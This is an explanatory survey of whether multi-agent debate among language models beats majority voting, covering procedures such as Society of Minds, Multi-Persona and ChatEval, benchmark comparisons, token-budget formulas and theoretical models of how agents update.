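# Does multi-agent LLM debate beat majority voting? Evidence and doubts

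## How multi-agent debate and majority voting work

A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently on different tries. Majority voting and multi-agent debate both make use of this variation. Majority voting collects several answers produced independently and keeps the most common one. In multi-agent debate, several model instances, called agents, answer the question, read one another's answers, and revise their own over one or more rounds. A vote usually settles any remaining disagreement.

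Debate takes more computation than majority voting, since every agent has to read the others' work and answer again, yet it usually doesn't produce a better answer. Debate often beats a model answering once, but most of that gain comes from having several answers, and majority voting achieves that part of the gain with less computation. The exceptions tend to involve agents that differ from one another or a set-up that favours correct answers over wrong ones.

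### The debate procedure

Many later studies start from the procedure in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2024), by Du, Li and colleagues, first posted in May 2023. Several copies of one model, called agents, each write a solution to the question without seeing the others' work. A new prompt then gives each agent the other agents' solutions, including their reasoning, and asks it to use them as additional information and answer again. This step can repeat for as many rounds as the budget allows. If the agents still disagree at the end, the majority answer is taken as final. Du and colleagues count the independent answers as round 1, so their usual set-up of three agents and two rounds includes only one exchange.

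Their example uses two agents and three rounds. The agents must find the total number of gems in a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. In round 1, the first agent makes an algebra mistake and reaches 225 by trial and error, while the second correctly finds 140 rubies, 280 emeralds and a total of 595 gems. In round 2, the first agent corrects the number of rubies but miscounts the emeralds and answers 560. In round 3, it changes its answer to 595.

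An exchange can also produce an answer that no agent started with. Asked to calculate 8 + 14 × 15 + 20 − 3 × 26, three agents first answered 236, −214 and 210, all wrong. After one exchange, all three gave the correct answer, 160, which no vote over their first answers could have selected. Du and colleagues also show debates in which the agents converged on a wrong answer.

How fast agents converge depends on the prompt. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, agents built on GPT-3.5 reached 96.1% consensus after three rounds when a short prompt told them to base their update on the other answers. A longer prompt that offered those answers only as advice lowered consensus to 92.3%, and the slower debates were more accurate. Accuracy also depends on what the agents can read. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, debate scored 71.1% when agents saw each other's reasoning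 and 63.0% when they saw only final answers, which is no better than the 63.9% a model scored by answering once. This is some of the paper's better evidence that agents do more than count votes, though it comes from 100 questions.

### Variants

The term "multi-agent debate" also covers many other procedures. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, reviewed 141 studies and found no widely accepted definition. They found that, by default, every agent sees every other agent's messages word for word, and a vote closes the debate. They report that researchers adopted this default by convention, without systematically comparing it with the alternatives.

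Three named systems matter for the comparisons with voting, including the comparison in *Should we be going MAD?* (Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024). Smit and colleagues use the name "Society of Minds" for the procedure of Du and colleagues, with the option of summarising answers before passing them on.

Multi-Persona comes from Liang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*. They worried that a model asked to reflect on its own answer tends to stick with it, even when it is wrong. So they set up two debaters who speak in turn, and instructed the second to disagree with the first. A third model instance acts as judge. It can end the debate after any round if it finds a solution, and if the rounds run out, it extracts an answer from the transcript. One of their test questions asks how often a circle turns while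 rolling once around another circle three times its radius. The judge chose four rather than the more obvious three, after the opposing debater pointed out the extra turn that comes from going round the circle. Later papers often call the debaters "angel" and "devil", but the names are not used consistently. In Liang and colleagues' diagram, the devil speaks first and the angel corrects it, whereas Smit and colleagues use "devil" for the debater told to disagree.

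Chan, Chen and colleagues (2023) built *ChatEval* to rate the quality of text, and later researchers adapted it to answering questions. Its agents have different personas and can respond in three ways: one after another, with each reading what came before; all at once, which removes any advantage of speaking order; or all at once, with an extra model summarising each round for everyone. The agents don't have to agree, and the result is their majority vote, or their average if the task calls for a score.

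Other variants change which agents read each other's answers. In fully connected exchange (some papers call it decentralised), every agent reads all the others. Sparse exchange removes some of those links. In *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology*, Li, Du and colleagues (2024) placed six agents in a ring where each read only its two neighbours, leaving two fifths of the possible links. Accuracy on maths problems stayed about the same or improved slightly, and the agents had over 40% less text to read. Researchers have since built elaborate systems for choosing the links, and *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (2026) examines whether these clearly beat picking peers at random. In centralised exchange, one agent collects the others' answers and writes the updated response each round.

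Researchers number debate rounds differently. Li and colleagues, like Du and colleagues, count the independent answers as round 1, while Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, count them as round 0. "Two rounds" therefore means one exchange in the first two papers and two exchanges in the third.

All of these systems differ from judged debate, an older proposal with a similar name. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a zero-sum game in which two models, each trained to win, argue before a human judge who picks the winner. The purpose is to let the judge supervise models more capable than the judge is, and the proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Multi-Persona also has a judge, but that judge is another model instance that helps the group reach an answer and isn't used to supervise a stronger system.

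### Why voting raises accuracy

Debate is usually compared with self-consistency, which is majority voting over several independently sampled reasoning paths from one model. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They prompt the model to reason step by step and sample many solutions with some randomness, instead of always taking the most likely next word as earlier work did. They then discard the reasoning and choose the most common final answer. With 40 samples per question, the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a large Google model from 2022, rose from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K. Weighting each answer by the probability the model gave it did no better, at 74.1%.

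Their explanation is that a problem usually has many routes to its one right answer, while mistakes scatter over many wrong ones. The arithmetic is easiest to see with two options. Take five independent agents, each right 60% of the time. The majority is right whenever three, four or five of them are:

- exactly three right: 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² = 34.6%
- exactly four right: 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 = 25.9%
- all five right: 0.6⁵ = 7.8%

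If five agents each answer correctly 60% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is correct 68.3% of the time, even though they never communicate. With 25 such agents, the figure is about 85%. This is an example of Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about human juries.

With more than two options, the right answer can win without a majority. If it comes up 40% of the time and three wrong answers come up 20% each, a large enough vote will almost surely pick it. Choi and colleagues prove more generally that, for independent agents, the vote's chance of success approaches certainty as the number of agents grows, provided the right answer is the single most probable one.

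Unlike debate, majority voting needs answers that can be counted, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. It has no obvious meaning for an essay.

### When the voters share a mistake

The 68.3% figure assumes that the agents make mistakes independently. Suppose instead that all five give the same answer on a random half of the questions, and that this answer is right 60% of the time. If they still err independently on the other half, the majority vote is right 64.1% of the time overall. Adding agents improves accuracy only on the second half, so overall accuracy cannot exceed 80%, however many agents vote.

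*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the general formula. Let each of N agents be right with probability p, and let ρ be the average correlation between any two agents' being right. The variance of the share of correct votes is then

p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

As N grows, this variance approaches zero if ρ is zero, but it never falls below p(1 − p)ρ if ρ is positive. In the example just given, ρ is 0.5, so by this measure five agents are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and a million agents are equivalent to about two.

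Real models do share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models are more likely to err in the same way if they share a developer or base architecture, or if both are accurate, so using better models does not remove the problem. Mixing developers may not remove it either. On the multiple-choice legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best one, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions. That comparison is slightly unfair to voting, since using the best model requires knowing beforehand which one it is. How often models share mistakes also depends on the subject. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tested a panel of four models from different families. All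 four agreed on an answer marked wrong for 6 of 198 graduate-level science questions, though two of those were grading errors, and for none of 530 maths problems.

Voting makes the agents' most likely answer even more likely to be chosen, so it lowers accuracy when that answer is wrong. Five independent agents who are each right 40% of the time on a two-option question produce a correct majority 31.7% of the time. An average over many questions can hide this effect, because a model that is right 60% of the time overall may be nearly always right on some questions and nearly always wrong on others. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models on 198 hard science problems and analyzed each problem separately. Voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the problems for the Qwen model and 65.7% for the Llama model. Yet average accuracy rose slightly, from 34.2%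 to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because accuracy rose sharply on a few problems.

### The vote inside a debate

In a multi-agent debate, several agents answer a question independently, discuss their answers, and usually vote on a final one. Without the discussion, this is majority voting, which Choi and colleagues define as a debate with zero rounds. A debate's gain over the single-answer baseline, the accuracy of one model answering once, therefore combines the gain from voting with whatever the discussion added or took away. Comparing debate only with a single answer doesn't separate these two effects. The main comparison in *ChatEval* was of this kind. Two ChatGPT agents matched human preferences on 60.0% of 80 questions, against 53.8% for one agent, but those five extra questions might have come from the discussion or just from asking twice.

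Du and colleagues included a majority-voting baseline. They took the vote over six answers, the same number that three debating agents produce by answering twice each. The model was GPT-3.5, and the scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | Single answer | Vote over six answers | Debate, three agents, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.0 | 75.0 | 81.8 |
| GSM8K | 77.0 | 81.0 | 85.0 |
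| MMLU | 63.9 | 67.0 | 71.1 |
| Valid chess moves | 29.3 | 36.0 | 45.2 |

Debate scored highest in every row, but majority voting alone achieved roughly half of debate's gain over a single answer on the first three tasks. On a fifth task, writing short biographies, debate scored 73.8% against 66.0% for a single answer, but there was no way to take a vote.

Debate's lead over voting is small on any one task. On GSM8K it is four percentage points, and the reported margins of error on the first three tasks range from two to five points. But debate also led on two further samples of GSM8K and with GPT-4. Ten agents debating for two rounds, producing 20 answers, beat a majority vote over 50 answers by about four points on each of three tasks. Taken alone, these results make a fair case that discussion helps, but later and broader tests have given that conclusion much less support.

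A comparison of debate with majority voting measures different things depending on how many answers the vote includes. Voting over the debate's own opening answers isolates the effect of the discussion. Letting both methods use the same amount of a named resource shows which method uses it better. Du and colleagues matched the number of generated answers, which does not account for the text that debating agents must read. Choi and colleagues let the vote use only the five opening answers, while five agents who then debate for two rounds generate fifteen.

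## What head-to-head tests found

The first broad comparison of multi-agent debate with other methods found none that was best everywhere. Smit and colleagues used GPT-3.5 on seven sets of questions and ran three debate systems against self-consistency, single answers and a few other prompting methods. They tried several settings of each, such as different numbers of agents or rounds. These are the best scores each method reached, in per cent:

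| Dataset | Single answer | Self-consistency | Society of Minds | ChatEval | Multi-Persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical licensing exam) | 60 | 60 | 64 | 60 | 58 |
| PubMedQA (medical research) | 75 | 74 | 74 | 75 | 70 |
| MMLU, medical topics | 76 | 78 | 73 | 71 | 72 |
| CosmosQA (reading comprehension) | 45 | 46 | 44 | 45 | 46 |
| CIAR (counter-intuitive arithmetic) | 50 | 56 | 56 | 48 | 52 |
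| GPQA (expert-level science) | 33 | 24 | 27 | 26 | 29 |
| Chess | 27 | 27 | 26 | 32 | 33 |

CIAR has only 50 questions, so each one is worth two percentage points. The paper's median of 29 for self-consistency on GPQA looks like a misprint because it is higher than the best score. Excluding GPQA, Society of Minds had a higher median than self-consistency on MedQA and chess, and a lower one on the other four datasets.

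Comparing best scores also favors methods with many settings, because each method's best setting is chosen on the same questions used to score it. Smit and colleagues therefore ran a second test, choosing each method's settings on two datasets and scoring it on a third dataset of the same kind. On medical questions, self-consistency and Medprompt scored highest. Both combine several answers without debate. On the other questions, a single answer beat every method except self-consistency and Multi-Persona.

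The same paper contains one of the best early results for debate. Multi-Persona instructs its second debater to disagree, and on average its debates produced less accurate answers than the first debater's opening answer. Smit and colleagues changed the instruction to "you should agree with the other agents X% of the time". On 376 questions from the US medical licensing exam, a high X raised Multi-Persona's accuracy by about 15% and Society of Minds' by about 5%, while ChatEval's hardly changed. With X at 90, Multi-Persona went from the worst method on MedQA to the best. On CIAR, a high X lowered accuracy, probably because the obvious answer to those questions is often wrong. The 90% setting also helped with GPT-4 but not with Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from Mistral.

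First place on MedQA is less secure than it looks, though. The paper describes the 376 tuning questions as a subset of MedQA but reports a score on the full set of 1,273. On that description, about 30% of the test questions had already helped to choose the prompt. Tuning a single number can't overfit very badly, so some of the gain is probably real. But a debater that agrees 90% of the time does little debating, and much of the gain may come from removing a harmful instruction.

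In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) repeated the set-up of Du and colleagues on GSM8K. Debate slightly beat a majority vote over three answers, but clearly lost to a vote over as many answers as the debate had generated. Du and colleagues had found that debate beat voting on the same task, also with equal numbers of answers. Differences this small probably depend on details such as the sample of questions or the wording of the prompts.

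### Voting over the opening answers

Choi and colleagues compared five-agent debates with a vote over the same agents' opening answers. They tested two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama3.1-8B, on seven benchmarks. They tried fully connected, sparse and centralised debates with two, three and five exchanges. The table shows average accuracy in per cent, using the debate setup with the highest average for each model.

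| Model and tasks | Single answer | Best debate | Vote over five answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, all seven tasks | 72.1 | 73.8 | 76.9 |
| Qwen, without arithmetic | 70.5 | 73.4 | 73.2 |
| Llama, all seven tasks | 62.0 | 69.9 | 72.4 |
| Llama, without arithmetic | 60.2 | 67.4 | 69.7 |

Voting wins on both models, but its lead on Qwen comes entirely from arithmetic. On 100 arithmetic questions, Qwen scored 99% by voting, 81.4% with a single answer and 76% in the debate shown here. Without arithmetic, debate and voting are about level on Qwen. Debate is 0.2 points ahead, but that lead is doubtful because another table in the same paper gives a lower formal-logic score for the same debate, which would reduce debate's average to 72.9%. On Llama, voting leads by about two points with or without arithmetic.

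Longer debates did worse. Qwen's score in fully connected debate fell from 73.8% after two exchanges to 70.5% after five. Debate beat voting on some individual tasks, but only by a few questions. Its 2.7-point lead on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, amounts to eight questions out of 300. When the agents had different personas, debate led by five questions out of 272 on professional medicine but trailed by nearly five points on GSM8K. With the larger Qwen2.5-32B model, voting matched or beat every debate on both tasks that Choi and colleagues tried.

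### What counts as an equal budget

These votes had a much smaller budget than the debates they were up against. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives a formula for a debate's total cost in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Suppose K agents debate for T rounds, counting the independent answers as round 1, and each agent reads the others' latest answers before writing a new one. Let r be the written answer's share of the tokens in one ordinary attempt, which consists of a prompt and an answer. The debate then uses as many tokens as k independent attempts, where

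k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r.

The first term covers the KT answers that the agents write. The second covers the reading they do in the T − 1 later rounds. In each of those rounds, each of the K agents reads K − 1 answers, and reading one answer counts as r of an attempt.

With five agents, three rounds and r = 0.5, the formula gives 15 + 20 = 35. A debate like those of Choi and colleagues therefore uses about as many tokens as 35 single attempts, yet such debates lost to a vote over five answers. At the same r, the three-agent, two-round debate of Du and colleagues uses as many tokens as nine attempts, so their vote over six answers had a slightly smaller budget. If agents re-read every earlier round in full, the 35 becomes more than 52. The formula weights reading and writing a token equally, although providers usually charge less for reading.

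In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) compared debate with voting on 23 open models, most of them small, using nine answers per question for each method. In the debates, three agents answered independently in the first round and then debated for two more. Over four tasks of 100 questions each, a single answer averaged 80.4%, debate 84.4% and voting 84.8%. Debate and voting differed clearly only on CommonsenseQA, where voting led by 2.3 points.

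The two methods generated about the same amount of text, but debate took 1.6 times as long and used 3.4 times as many tokens in total. That is more than the formula's maximum of 2.3 times for this set-up, because the agents processed a growing transcript. Most of this extra work did not improve accuracy. In a separate test on ten teams of mixed models, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after the first exchange, then stayed flat through round five.

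The growing transcript also caused a measurement error. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and five of the models wrote such long reasoning that the transcript left no room for an answer. Their agents returned blank answers, which the scoring counted as wrong. In one set of comparisons, debate appeared to trail voting by 1.84 points, but the gap shrank to 0.06 when Ferreira and colleagues gave the models more room. Other studies of long debates could contain the same error, though it probably doesn't explain the decline that Choi and colleagues saw, since they capped every answer at 512 tokens.

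Tests that count all tokens have also found no advantage for debate. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi had five copies of Llama3.1-8B debate 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, for three rounds. Debate scored 56.7% and used 19,571 tokens per question, while a vote over 16 answers scored 58.1% and used 13,982. Given the margin of error, debate could be anywhere from 6.5 points behind voting to 3.5 points ahead, so the result rules out a large advantage for debate but doesn't show that voting is better. A vote on the debaters' first answers would have used 78% fewer tokens than the full debate and scored an estimated 0.8 points lower.

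Debate uses more tokens with models that reason at length before answering. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) measured token use for Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, on a harder version of GSM8K. Debate used 22,346 tokens per question, about 12 times as many as a single answer. When each agent revised its own answer without seeing the others' answers, the total was 12,461.

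A single model could also spend the extra tokens thinking longer. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) compared this with debate on questions that require linking several facts. They either gave one model the whole budget of thinking tokens or split it between two debaters, which answered and criticised each other before another model call chose the final answer. With 500 tokens, the single model averaged 39.0% and debate 38.0%. At larger budgets, the single model was also either the best system or statistically tied with the best.

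Debate led only at the smallest budget, 100 tokens, by 37.0% to 29.0%. That is too few tokens for either method to reason usefully. The widest gap at that budget came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Tran and Kiela found that the budget setting on Gemini models did not reliably control the amount of thinking.

### Debates between different models

Most of these debates were between copies of one model, which are likely to share mistakes. In *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) proposed mixing different models to address this. They first tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks with four models, using about six model calls per question. No method significantly beat a single step-by-step answer in more than a fifth of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. Self-consistency did better. With OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, it had the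 top score on five of the seven benchmarks where a vote is possible.

This comparison was partly unfair to debate because two of the five debate methods, Society of Minds and ChatEval, didn't ask the models to think step by step. That instruction raised GPT-4o-mini's MMLU score from 65.3% to 80.7% without any debate, and both methods improved when Zhang and colleagues added it.

Each answer in the mixed debates came from either GPT-4o-mini or Llama3.1-70B, chosen at random. Society of Minds averaged 76.7% over the nine benchmarks with this mix, compared with 74.3% using only GPT-4o-mini and 69.9% using only Llama. Mixing improved debate, but the paper doesn't compare this with a vote among answers from the same two models, so it can't show whether the discussion mattered. There is some reason to doubt that it did, since self-consistency with GPT-4o-mini alone averaged 80.4% on the seven benchmarks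 where a vote is possible, against 80.0% for the mixed debate.

Ferreira and colleagues ran the missing comparison on smaller models. They formed 80 teams of three different models and compared each team's debate with a vote over nine independent answers from the same three models. Voting won by 1.04 points, 89.4% to 88.4%, with an uncertainty range of 0.52 to 1.61 points. On a second sample of questions, it won by 0.93 points. Debate beat voting in only 83 of 320 pairings of team and task.

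Through discussion, teams of different models corrected 63.7% of their wrong initial majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical models. But a larger vote using the same number of answers corrected at least as many. Debate's deficit against voting disappeared in larger teams, where five agents drawn from four models did about as well as a vote over fifteen answers. So there is a good case for using several models, but these tests give little reason to make them debate.

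### An audit of nine studies, and a result in debate's favour

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also collected results from nine published studies of multi-agent systems, most of them debates. On average, the multi-agent systems were 4.2 percentage points less accurate than votes over several answers or single models on a matched budget, and they did no better in 74% of 474 comparisons. Multi-agent systems beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those the lead disappeared once the baseline could combine several answers. Most of those 53 leads were small enough to be due to chance.

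These averages don't represent the wider research literature. Six of the nine studies are sceptical audits, and the author chose the first five without a systematic search. Zhang and colleagues supply 180 of the 516 configurations, and leaving them out reduces the average deficit to 2.9 points. In the two studies that matched a resource such as thinking tokens, the deficit was 1.2 points. The nine also include Smit, Choi, and Tran and Kiela, so the audit mostly repeats evidence that readers of those papers have already seen.

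The only study in the audit in which multi-agent systems beat majority voting on average is *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, by Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026). They tested Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions and estimated each method's computing time, including the time spent moving the model's weights in and out of memory. Each method could use up to about 20 times the computing time of a single answer. A single answer scored 64.3%, majority voting (self-consistency) 68.7% and debate 70.0%. Mixture-of-agents scored highest, at 71.4%. In this method, several model instances answer the question, further layers of instances rewrite those answers after reading all of them, and a final instance combines the results.

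Self-consistency levelled off at about ten answers, so a larger budget helped it little, while the multi-agent methods could still improve. But debate's lead was 13 questions in 1,000, which chance could easily produce. Wunderlich and colleagues also compared the best configuration of each method, and debate had more to choose from because both the number of agents and the number of rounds could vary. Its best configuration used four agents and two rounds, which means one exchange, and adding rounds didn't help on this test. Mixture-of-agents had a larger lead, but it fell 7.2 points behind an equal-token vote in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test, which used a smaller Llama model on MMLU-Pro.

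### Small models and countable answers

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models far weaker than the best models of late 2026. Ferreira and colleagues deliberately chose small models because a frontier model gets nearly everything right on standard benchmarks, which leaves debate little to improve. The same comparison could give different results on problems that are hard for today's best models. Tran and Kiela's tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro come closest to that comparison, but that model is from 2025.

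Reasoning models may change their answers less in response to discussion. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode changed between 2% and 6% of its answers, while non-reasoning models of similar size changed between 42% and 90%. If stronger reasoning models also change few answers, debate would have fewer chances to correct or mislead them, but results from one small model are weak evidence that they do.

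Most of the tests also use multiple-choice questions or arithmetic, where counting votes is easy. Evidence on open-ended work is scarce. Choi and colleagues had models summarise 30 news articles and found that debate barely changed how many words the summaries shared with reference summaries. Ferreira and colleagues had models write biographies, and 55.6% of the checkable claims were correct after debate, compared with 54.6% for a model writing alone. Nine independent biographies scored 64.6%, but they were pooled before scoring, so that figure isn't directly comparable.

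One of debate's clearest wins came in programming. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, a system called AgentVerse solved 85.6% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short coding tasks, compared with 78.1% for a single step-by-step answer. However, AgentVerse also runs the programs and gives the agents the results, feedback that the single model did not receive.

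## Why discussion adds little, and when it can add more

An agent that reads other agents' answers can correct a mistake or be talked out of a right answer. If the agents are copies of one model and weigh every answer they read equally, these two effects cancel out on average. Discussion also makes the agents' answers more alike, which weakens the final vote. Debate can beat voting only if something in the exchange favours correct answers or the agents start with different information.

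### Agents that count answers

Choi and colleagues turned this idea into a mathematical theory. In it, each agent has a weight for every possible answer and picks an answer at random, with chances proportional to the weights. It then reads the previous round's answers, including its own, and adds one to an answer's weight for each agent that gave it, whatever the reasons given.

Let p be an agent's chance of answering correctly, which is the share of its weight on the right answer, and let S be its total weight. Suppose it reads n answers, each right with probability p. On average, this adds np to the weight on the right answer and n to the total, so the agent's expected new chance of being right is

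(Sp + np)/(S + n) = p.

A process like this, whose expected next value equals its current value, is called a martingale. A single debate can raise or lower the agents' accuracy, but the theorem implies that their individual accuracy does not change on average.

The theorem assumes that each agent is as likely to be right as the agents it reads are on average. Identical agents meet this condition if they all read each other, and so do agents who reread only their own answers, but agents in a ring may not. Suppose four agents in a ring all start with a weight of 1 on each of two possible answers, and only the first answers correctly. The agent opposite does not see that answer, so its chance of being right falls to 1/5, while the other three are at 2/5. Its neighbours are now more likely to be right than it is, so its own accuracy should rise in the next round. Choi and colleagues show that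 even when agents differ, the group's average accuracy stays level if all agents read each other and have the same total weight.

The theorem covers individual agents, and discussion has a slightly worse effect on their vote. Suppose five identical agents each start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one. As in the earlier voting example, each agent is right 60% of the time, and their opening vote is right 68.3% of the time. The table shows what happens after each agent has read all five answers.

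| Agents right at first | Chance of this | Each agent's accuracy next | Vote's accuracy next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 30% | 16.3% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 40% | 31.7% |
| 2 | 23.0% | 50% | 50.0% |
| 3 | 34.6% | 60% | 68.3% |
| 4 | 25.9% | 70% | 83.7% |
| 5 | 7.8% | 80% | 94.2% |

Averaged over these cases, each agent is still right 60% of the time, but the vote is now right only 66.7% of the time. The agents have all read the same answers, so they tend to be right or wrong together. The correlation between any two agents' correctness has risen from zero to 0.05, and further rounds would raise it towards a limit of about 0.12. If the weights were reversed, with 2 on the right answer and 3 on the wrong one, the exchange would raise the vote's accuracy from 31.7% to 33.3%. In both cases, discussion moves the vote's accuracy closer to that of a single agent.

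This effect is much stronger in real debates. In the MMLU-Pro test by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, all five agents ended up agreeing on a wrong answer for 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers.

### Do agents only count?

As evidence for the theory, Choi and colleagues report that agents' average accuracy stays nearly flat from round to round. For Qwen2.5-7B, it stayed at about 80% on professional medicine through five rounds and rose only from 82.3% to 83.4% on CommonsenseQA. But it fell from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic, which doesn't fit the claim. The same model scored 81.4% on arithmetic when answering once, but the first point on its arithmetic curve is 54.0%, so the curves seem to start after the first exchange. If so, they leave out the largest change, the initial drop in accuracy.

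A more direct test supports the theory better. Choi and colleagues ran the next round of a formal-logic debate five times and compared the agents' average accuracy afterward with their accuracy before that round. Across six comparisons, the change ranged from a 0.5-point fall to a 2.3-point rise.

Even a perfectly flat curve wouldn't prove that agents only count how many messages back each answer, since corrections and new mistakes can cancel out for other reasons. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, tested the counting assumption on two small models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo3-7B. They took debates in which some opening answers were right and others wrong, and changed only the messages that one agent read. If agents only counted, a full correct response would have the same effect as one short message backing the same answer. For agents that had started out wrong, it typically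 had the effect of about two short messages on GPQA and more than three on MMLU-Redux, a re-checked version of MMLU.

Zhao and colleagues also removed the stated answers from correct and wrong explanations of equal length. Agents favoured the right answer more after reading the correct explanations, on both tests and with both models, and even the smallest gap multiplied the odds by about seven. That alone doesn't rule out that agents simply count answers, because a model can often infer the missing answer from an explanation. But correct explanations also helped more than wrong ones hurt, which is harder to explain by counting. Du and colleagues' earlier finding that debate worked better when agents saw each other's reasoning also suggests that agents do more than count. The theory is therefore more useful as a baseline than as a description of what agents do.

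### A theorem in debate's favour

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, reach the opposite conclusion from different assumptions. Their agents evaluate other models' answers, but they discuss and vote among themselves, so this is multi-agent debate and not judged debate. In their theory, each agent has beliefs about which "concept", or interpretation, fits the question. They assume that:

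- the true concept fits the question best and most often leads to the right answer;
- no agent rules out any concept at the start;
- agents' responses are independent once the concept is fixed;
- at least one opening response fits the true concept better than any other concept.

From these assumptions, Hu and colleagues argue that accuracy rises every round and that the final vote beats a vote on the opening answers.

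The proof has a serious gap because it assumes that the opening vote can be only slightly more accurate than the average agent, and that this advantage becomes negligible in large groups. But that advantage is the whole benefit of voting, and it grows with group size when agents are independent and usually right. The proof also assumes that accuracy rises whenever one response points to the true concept, even if several others point to a wrong one. Agents are also no longer independent once they have read each other's answers.

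The experiments are better evidence for debate than the theorem is. Seven agents gave opening answers and then debated for up to ten rounds. Debate beat a majority vote in 15 of 22 combinations of model and dataset, though most of the leads were small. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did better with debate on all six datasets, including a rise from 77.8% to 81.8% on LLMBar, where the task is to pick the response that better follows an instruction. But with Llama3.1-8B, debate scored 74.0% on questions about sport, compared with 81.8% for voting. The debates could generate up to 77 answers per question while the vote had only seven, so a larger vote might have done as well as debate.

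### When corrections outnumber new mistakes

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a simple formula for when discussion helps individual agents. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent becomes right with probability a, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability b. If a share p of agents is right, the expected change in accuracy is

(1 − p)a − pb.

Accuracy falls whenever p is above a/(a + b). With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the threshold is 75%. Agents that start at 60% accuracy rise to 66% after one round, while agents that start at 90% fall to 84%, and both groups approach 75% if the debate continues. The same discussion can therefore help weak agents and harm strong ones, even though a wrong agent is three times as likely to correct its answer as a right agent is to abandon one.

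The martingale theorem is consistent with this formula. In the example with weights 3 and 2, a wrong agent has a 54% chance of being right in the next round, and a right agent has a 36% chance of being wrong. The threshold is therefore 0.54/(0.54 + 0.36), or 60%, which equals the agents' starting accuracy.

The formula assumes that both rates stay constant however many other agents are right, which is unrealistic because agents are more likely to follow a large majority. It can also predict a debate's outcome only if the rates come from separate data, because rates taken from the same debate just describe what happened in it.

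### Favouring correct answers

One way to improve debate is to make right answers harder to abandon than wrong ones. Choi and colleagues tested an extreme version with Qwen2.5-7B, using the answer key to lock in an agent's answer as soon as it was right. This "oracle" debate averaged 82% to 84% accuracy over seven tasks, compared with 76.9% for voting and at most about 73% for ordinary debate.

The oracle is not a fair measure of what discussion could achieve, because an agent that can keep trying until its answer matches the key will often succeed by luck, especially with only two options. On one such task, choosing the more helpful or harmless of two texts, the oracle scored up to 66%, against 48.7% for voting. On arithmetic, it did worse than voting even with the answer key, scoring at most 94% while voting scored 99%.

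Two practical versions use the majority answer in place of the answer key. In the "conformist" version, an agent keeps its answer if it matched the previous round's majority. In the "follower" version, an agent adopts that majority answer 30% of the time and otherwise answers again. Both scored higher on average than ordinary debate, but neither exceeded 76.3%, slightly below voting. Much of their gain probably comes from preserving the result of the opening vote, which was available without any debate.

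### Confidence and diverse first answers

Agents could also give more weight to answers stated with high confidence. In the five-agent example, suppose three agents are right and two are wrong. If the right answers count double, each agent's chance of being right rises from 60% to 69%. If the wrong answers count double, it falls to 50%. Stated confidence therefore helps only if agents are more confident when they are right. There is some reason to doubt that it would help, since Wang and colleagues found that weighting votes by the model's own probabilities didn't improve self-consistency.

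Diverse opening answers also help because they make it more likely that at least one agent is right. Zhao and colleagues focus on questions where some agent has the right answer but the majority is wrong. Debate can do better than majority voting if the agents adopt that answer, or if they find a right answer that none of them had at first, but it does worse when it overturns a correct majority.

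To get more varied answers, they made many copies of one model, added a little random noise to each copy's weights, and chose four copies whose answers complemented each other. One such team, built from Qwen3-4B, answered 300 MMLU-Redux questions. At least one agent began with the right answer on 84.0% of them, but the opening vote was right on only 72.3%. After five exchanges and a final decision, the team scored 76.3%, so debate gained four of a possible 11.7 points. By then, at least one agent had the right answer on only 76.3% of questions, because discussion had helped some correct minorities win but had led others to give up the right answer.

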